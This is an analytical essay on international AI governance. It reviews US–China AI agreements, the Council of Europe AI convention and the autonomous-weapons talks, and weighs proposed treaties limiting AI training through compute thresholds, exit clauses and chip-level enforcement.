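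Some cases do not fit any of these explanations well. Britain and France both joined the International Criminal Court even though its prosecutor can open cases without a political vote and their own soldiers could face charges. France has also accepted binding penalties within the European Union. In 2005 the EU's top court ordered it to pay €20 million, plus about €58 million for every further six months of delay, because it had failed for years to enforce fishing rules. France had no veto over the judgment, and it probably accepted this because EU membership was worth far more to it than any single case.

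Even in the EU, governments have resisted automatic penalties for breaking budget rules. In 2003 finance ministers halted a procedure that could have led to fines against France and Germany for excessive deficits. In 2011 the EU adopted a version of reverse consensus, under which such a fine goes ahead unless a large majority of governments votes against it. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became the first to face fines under the new rule, but the European Commission, which has to propose the amount, recommended zero.

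## What the major AI powers have accepted so far

No AI agreement that the United States or China has signed contains any penalty for a breach, unlike the rule that could have fined Spain and Portugal. The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI models, so a treaty to limit AI development would need both. Their conduct so far is a rough guide to what they might accept.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

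*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned meeting as the first official US–China talks devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents.

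Each government published its own account. China's official list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the AI arrangement seventh of eight items. The American account is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI, which closely matches the Chinese one.

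The two texts still use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout. Asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

Very little in either text could bind anyone. The governments "agree to establish" a channel and to hold another exchange of views by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A document can be a treaty whatever its title, but only if the states intend to create legal obligations, and two separate summaries of a summit are weak evidence of that intent. Either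 government could stop taking part without notice or penalty.

The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would be useful only if both governments were willing to talk during an incident.

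### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

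China's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the state news agency's Chinese-language report, 杨 and 王 (2026) write that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They report one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for relations in general, which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also records. China may have agreed to more in private, but a government can easily deny a promise it has not publicly confirmed. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

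Even in Bessent's broadest version, the understanding is probably shallow. American policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Involved" could also describe an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice, and a foreign government would struggle to tell that officer from one who examined each target. The understanding would deepen if human approval began to slow an army in battle, because both sides would then have a reason to abandon it.

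It goes further than the statement Xi and President Biden made in Lima in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered only one type of weapon, but both governments published it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, requires its members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, assess the risks, and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Israel were among the ten that signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

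The convention has two large forms of flexibility, the first of which is its exemption for security. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. A government doesn't have to point to a war or other emergency to use this exemption, whereas it may have to under the GATT's security exception.

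The second concerns private companies, which develop nearly all of the most capable models. A state must declare whether it will apply the convention's main obligations to companies or deal with the risks they pose by "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later. During the negotiations, the United States favoured a treaty that covered only public bodies unless a state chose to go further, while the European Commission wanted companies included. The compromise works like an opt-out, except that a state which uses it must still address the risks from private AI.

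The convention's members report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. There are no penalties, and a member can leave on about three months' notice. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, yet no signatory ratified it in the first year. The United States signed under Biden but has not ratified. Even with these exemptions, the treaty has not brought in the country with the leading AI companies, though the change of president probably explains this more than the treaty's terms do.

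### Declarations and the Paris Call

Governments have signed non-binding declarations more readily, but not consistently. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

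France tried again with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

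The United States refused to sign a pledge with no penalties about six weeks after it agreed to an incident channel with its chief rival. This is odd if the main obstacle to signing is what a document demands. The American government seems to care a great deal about whom an arrangement is with and whether it looks like a step towards international control.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the parent of the protocol on landmines, have discussed them since 2014. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions on using these weapons. At the sixth review conference, in December 2021, many members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The CCW works by consensus,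 and the United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, so the conference agreed only to more talks. In 2023 members asked their expert group to draft the elements of an "instrument" and report to the seventh review conference, scheduled for November 2026. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states had said the group's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

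In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it proposed a definition so narrow that an army could avoid the ban by fitting its weapons with an off switch. A weapon would need five features to be covered, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started.

CCW members have agreed to a strict rule before. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people, and the United States, China, Russia and India all joined the ban. No army had yet come to depend on these lasers, which offered little that other weapons did not. By contrast, armies already use some autonomy in air defence and drones, and expect to need more.

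### What the governments object to

The table summarises objections and positions that governments have stated in their own documents, speeches and votes.

| Government | Position on binding limits | Where it took this position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Talks are acceptable; "global governance" of AI is not | Statements by the White House science office and the president, 2026 |
| China | Favours rules under the UN; opposes exclusive groups and controls that hold back other countries' AI | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 |
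| Russia | Existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons | Papers for the CCW and the UN |
| India | Binding rules on autonomous weapons are premature; the CCW is the right forum | CCW statements and UN votes |
| European Union | Accepts binding rules and fines at home, but not for military or national security uses | AI Act, 2024 |

The American objection is the most categorical. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes his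 concern as rules that could constrain the technology. None of these statements rules out a treaty between two countries with no international body in charge, but they don't suggest much interest in one.

China objects more to falling behind under rules than to the rules themselves. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reports that Xi said in the September talks that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, by contrast, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China would probably ask for relief from these restrictions as part of any deal, but American officials see them as the source of the American advantage.

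Asia Times reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, in July 2026. It adds that Chinese commentators expect that further American curbs will make the country's industry more self-sufficient. If the commentators are right, the threat of a trade ban would do less to bring China into an AI treaty than it did with the ozone treaty.

### Do shallow steps lead to deeper ones?

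Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda of the leaders' May summit, because a model from either country could help someone cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Supporters of modest first steps can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and agreed to their first limits on missiles in 1972. An incident channel might help similarly. To use it, officials would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous incident, and any treaty with penalties would need the same definition. If several incidents followed, the two governments would also share a record of what had gone wrong.

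The sequence from 1963 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the missile crisis of 1962 may have been the main cause of both the hotline and the test ban treaty. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to want them, and talks on a test ban had already begun in 1958.

The opposite view is that small agreements let leaders claim success and relieve the pressure to do more. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the governments both used the phrase "strategic stability" in their accounts of the May summit but meant different things by it, which she calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". The best example for this view is the CCW talks, which have produced principles and drafts after more than ten years. Governments that oppose a treaty can answer any proposal to negotiate elsewhere by saying that the CCW is already handling the subject. Downs's comparison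 of environmental agreements also supports this view, since those that began with soft terms achieved less.

The evidence on the current arrangements favours the sceptics, but for a narrower reason than the one they give. The Montreal Protocol began modestly and became strict because its members had agreed in advance how to tighten it. The US–China dialogue has no such procedure, and Kratsios has publicly set a limit on where it may lead. But there is little sign that the dialogue displaced anything better, because neither government was considering a binding treaty. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the September plans for working-level talks and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. The first real test of that effort would be agreement on a definition of "incident", or on a duty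 to report one within a set time.

### Conduct without an offer

Neither government has yet had to accept or reject a treaty with inspections and penalties, and its present behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would respond than it may seem. A government with the payoffs in the earlier weapons example, where mutual restraint is worth 3 and a race only 1, would sign a treaty that reliably stopped both sides. A government that expected to win the race, and valued it at 3.5, would refuse the same treaty. Without a treaty, both governments would build, restrict their rival's supplies and talk about the need to lead, so an observer could not tell which one would sign.

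Refusing a weak agreement also doesn't show that a government would refuse a strict one, since it may reject an unenforced pledge because it expects its rival to cheat. Signing a weak agreement is equally weak evidence that a government would accept a strict one, because it gives up almost nothing by signing.

Stated objections may change even if they are sincere, or they may be an opening position in a negotiation that has not begun. For decades the Soviet Union treated on-site inspection as a cover for spying, but in 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let American inspectors into its missile bases.

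## Escape and exit in proposed limits on AI development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the full text of a proposed strict AI treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Finke assumes a similar limit on AI development and focuses on when members should loosen or end it.

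Both designs rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the total computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is very strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, in monitored facilities.

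| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Loosening the limits | The United States and China must both agree | Members must agree on safety conditions during the term |
| If members cannot agree | The limits stay | The limits lapse |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
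| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| What a departing state gives up | Its covered chips and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |
| After it leaves | Other states may still use force to stop dangerous AI work | No special penalty |

The designs differ most in what happens when members disagree. Suppose that after six years the United States believes it can safely train larger models, but China, which is further behind, does not. Under the first design, China can keep the limits in place, and the United States must either obey them or leave the treaty and surrender its chips. Under the second, the limits will already have lapsed unless both countries agreed to extend them. A government that is unsure of its future needs will probably prefer the second design, while one that mainly fears its rival will prefer the first.

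### Vetoes over inspections but not over force

The draft by Scher and colleagues puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council acts only by consensus and must approve every challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where a member suspects a violation. Either power can therefore block an inspection of its own territory. If both agree, the host must open the site within 24 hours but has a say in choosing the inspectors. The council also decides whether a member has broken the treaty, so each power has much the same protection as a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

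Some checks would not need a vote. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously, and the two powers would receive all the resulting information and continue their own intelligence work. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which allow a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The member should normally try sanctions first, and it must explain its actions publicly. The council reviews the action, but the member does not have to wait for its approval.

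A veto can therefore stop an inspection but not an air strike. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence, and might have to choose between trusting China and attacking it. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that clear rules make deterrence more reliable. They also set short deadlines, such as five days to answer an accusation, in the hope that members will wait for a ruling. But a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe, so such threats would probably be more credible against smaller states.

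### Two notice periods for two dangers

Finke recommends a four-month notice period, based on the emergency he thinks most likely to make a member leave. In this scenario, a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the limit before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but Finke uses the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility, which took about four months.

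This calculation assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider would need much less computing power. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could perform that much computation in about 12 days. A country could install them in an existing building, so four months' notice might be too long. Finke acknowledges that shorter construction times would change his answer. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

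Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for a different reason, to protect the remaining members from a departing one. With 10,000 H100s, a former member could reach the limit in little more than a day. The departing state must therefore use the year to move its covered chips and chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. It must also help inspectors certify that it can no longer train or run dangerous models.

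These exit terms are much harsher than those of past arms treaties, and enforcing them depends on the cooperation of a government that has just declared its supreme interests in danger. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause could also discourage states from joining. The chips used to train new models also run existing AI services, so a country that left would lose much of its ordinary use of AI along with its ability to train new models.

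The commentary on the draft suggests ways to make surrender less dependent on goodwill. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or they could move important data centres to third countries that could seize them. Each power would then have to trust that its rival would not disable or seize its computers during an unrelated crisis.

### Hardware that applies the limits

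Another proposal would build the limits into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip may perform only a set amount of computation before it needs a new licence from a government or treaty body. If the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or becomes very slow.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more adaptable system. Each AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could block the training of a model above a threshold unless the model passed certain safety checks. Members could change the rules only if every approver in a small group, probably the major powers, added a digital signature.

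Such a chip would detect and respond to a breach at once, so no government could veto the penalty afterwards. The political decision would instead be whether to renew the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules expires after a period, say three months, and the chips lock if nobody renews it. If renewal needed every approver's signature, any one of them could threaten to shut down everyone's AI. They therefore suggest that a majority could extend the existing rules. But with only three approvers, any two could still make demands of the third by refusing to sign.

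A state could not leave such an agreement overnight, because it could not unlock its existing chips on its own. A state with its own semiconductor industry could start making unrestricted chips again, but this would take time, giving the others a chance to react. The delay would work like a notice period that the departing state could not easily shorten.

The greatest danger is that one state secretly unlocks its chips. Its rival would still be bound, and the cheater could refuse to sign any change that would release the rival. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make the system unacceptable to many important states. They think a system that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, because a state that discovered cheating could immediately drop its own restraint. If they are right, the most automatic form of enforcement could be less stable than a threat to retaliate.

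The technology is also immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that a secure way to count computation on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That adds up to five and a half to eight years, which is longer than Finke's initial term. Scher and colleagues think deployment could be faster, with engineers modifying existing chips in one to two years if members already knew where the chips were.

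H100 chips already have counters that record how many operations they perform, but designers built these counters to find faults, not to catch a government that wants to cheat. Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Members would still need inspectors and an agreed response to what the inspectors found.

### Whether a suspension can be temporary

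A country that trained one model above the limit could obey the limit again the next day but would still have the model, just as a state that suspends an arms limit keeps the weapons it builds. It could copy the model, give it to its armed forces or use it for AI research. Even a short suspension would allow a lot of training. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so in a week they could perform about 60 times as much.

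In the earlier illustration of escape costs, a state could gain 3 by using the clause without real need, and would accept a cost of up to about 10.3 to use it in a genuine emergency. Suppose each use also gives the state a lead in AI development worth 30. Using the clause without need then brings 33, so the cost k must be above 33 to deter it. In an emergency, the state could get the same lead by quitting the treaty, without bearing this cost. It will therefore accept the cost only if its future membership is worth at least k.

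An average period of membership is now worth 3.2 + 0.2 × (30 − k), or 9.2 − 0.2k. The state will pay if

k ≤ 0.9 × (9.2 − 0.2k)/(1 − 0.9) = 82.8 − 1.8k.

A state in real difficulty will accept a penalty of at most about 29.6 for using the escape clause, and will leave the treaty if the penalty is higher. Preventing misuse of the clause requires a higher penalty, so no penalty can both prevent misuse and keep that state in the treaty.

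| Lead from each use | Cost must be above | State will pay at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 13 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 23 | 23.1 |
| 30 | 33 | 29.6 |

With these invented numbers, an escape clause can work only if the lead is worth less than about 20. Members could try to reduce the lead's value, for instance by making the state share the new model. They could also try to take the lead away from a state that quits. If a quitter kept nothing, the state would accept a cost of up to about 40.3 to remain a member, and any cost between 33 and 40.3 would work. Making a quitter surrender its chips is an attempt to take away its lead, but it cannot remove what engineers have learned or guarantee that nobody has hidden a copy of the model. Members would also have to tolerate the lead of a state that had used the clause.

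The lead might last longer under the treaty than earlier leads have. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, which suggests that rivals have matched each advance fairly quickly, but they were free to train new models. Under the treaty, they would have to wait for the lead to end or suspend their own obligations too. If everyone suspended them, the lead would be smaller, but the treaty would no longer restrain anyone.

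Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show how much depends on a quick response. They give mutual restraint a value of 1, and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Restraint is the better choice if

W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

Suppose winning an AI race is worth W times as much as staying in the treaty, racing carries a probability p of human extinction, and a state that cheats wins with probability q if humanity survives. If W is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, the state should cheat only if q is above about 74 percent. If W is 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. Rapid detection keeps q close to 50 percent because the other side can start racing almost immediately. These figures assume that losing to a rival is as bad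 as extinction. A government would probably prefer losing, and allowing for this would make cheating more attractive in the model.

The time available to respond to a secret programme may also shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower loses much of this help as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. But in the model, available computing power doubles every six months even while both sides pause, so two years into the pause a secret programme could catch up in 5.74 months.

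As the response time shrinks, countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents cooperation from the start. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and an invented path of AI progress, so they are not forecasts. The example still raises a serious problem for long pauses, such as the one from 2035 to 2040 in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China. Limits on chip production, which Scher and colleagues' council could impose, should make the response time shrink more slowly.

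An open suspension is safer than secret cheating in one respect, because rivals know about it immediately. But suspending late in a pause could be more dangerous than suspending early, since the state would have more computing power by then.

### Changing the limit

Members could adjust the threshold for everyone instead of letting one state suspend it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. This is faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, but either country can let an urgent restriction lapse, and other members would have no vote on the limits that bind them.

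The threshold would probably need frequent changes. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring begins, could produce a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is harder to observe than a data centre. AI models already help with such research, so some progress could continue on chips that members were using legally.

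A government may instead want to raise a threshold. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than its drafters intended. This growth is a reason to raise a threshold that only triggers reporting duties, but raising a safety limit could defeat its purpose. The United States and China could easily disagree about which case applied.

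Finke would tie any increase in the limits to conditions that show whether AI has become safer to develop, but he finds problems with each possible condition. An expert council might judge the evidence well, but governments may not share its tolerance for risk. A period without serious AI incidents is easier to verify. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident, and safe use of existing models is weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe. If the condition were a joint international AI project, a state whose participation was essential could block any relaxation by refusing to join.

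He therefore proposes that a new organisation spend the five-year term developing the conditions, which members would then have to accept. The fixed term makes joining less risky for a cautious government, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend those years preparing to expand immediately afterwards. Lobbyists on both sides could also focus their campaigns on the expiry date.

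### Permission for particular training runs

Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise exemptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. As with the Montreal Protocol's essential uses, exemptions would depend on whether the activity deserves permission rather than whether the state is in difficulty.

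Supervision could reduce the lead a state gains. For runs that need approval, inspectors would check the code and data beforehand, and the technical body could examine the model and pause its training. But the developer would keep the finished model, and other members would get access only with the developer's consent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it. This would be difficult without a third party that everyone trusted to hold the model.

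Another objection is that a military laboratory would have to reveal its work to inspectors from its main rival, who might refuse permission for reasons unrelated to safety. Exemptions therefore best suit narrow civilian projects, and would do little for a government that believed it needed a more powerful model to defend itself.

### Joining in stages

The draft's appendix describes a possible path to full membership. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only in the third stage, before putting the full treaty into effect.

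A gradual start would let each government test the other's honesty before giving up much. It would also allow training to continue while they built trust. But Scher and colleagues warn that delay spreads chips more widely and makes monitoring harder, and that a ban on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. They present the stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

A later deadline for one country would be even harder to accept. The Montreal Protocol could give developing countries ten extra years because their use of CFCs did not threaten anyone's military position. If China alone kept training for seven months after the United States stopped, it might erase the average American lead that Finke cites.

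A short delay for registering chips is more practical. The draft gives members 120 days to declare their covered chips and move them into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to find and could train a prohibited model fastest. But this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

### Chips for members only

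The draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another and forbid sales to outsiders. Like the ozone treaty's trade bans, this would give states a reason to join. The incentive would probably work best on countries that want to use AI but cannot make advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members decided to forbid that too.

This inducement is weaker for China, which makes some of its own AI chips and, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, has received smuggled chips equivalent to 100,000 to one million H100s. The same rule could give the United States a reason to stay out, because the treaty would presume that chip sales to China should go ahead.

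A state could also join, build up its supply of chips and then leave. The draft therefore treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a factory can supply a former member for many years. Even transfers between members would need approval from both the United States and China, which would have to consider whether the buyer might withdraw. This makes joining less attractive to countries that want their own chip industry. The rule also does not apply to factories a state already has, so the treaty would still depend on the surrender clause if the United States or China decided to leave.
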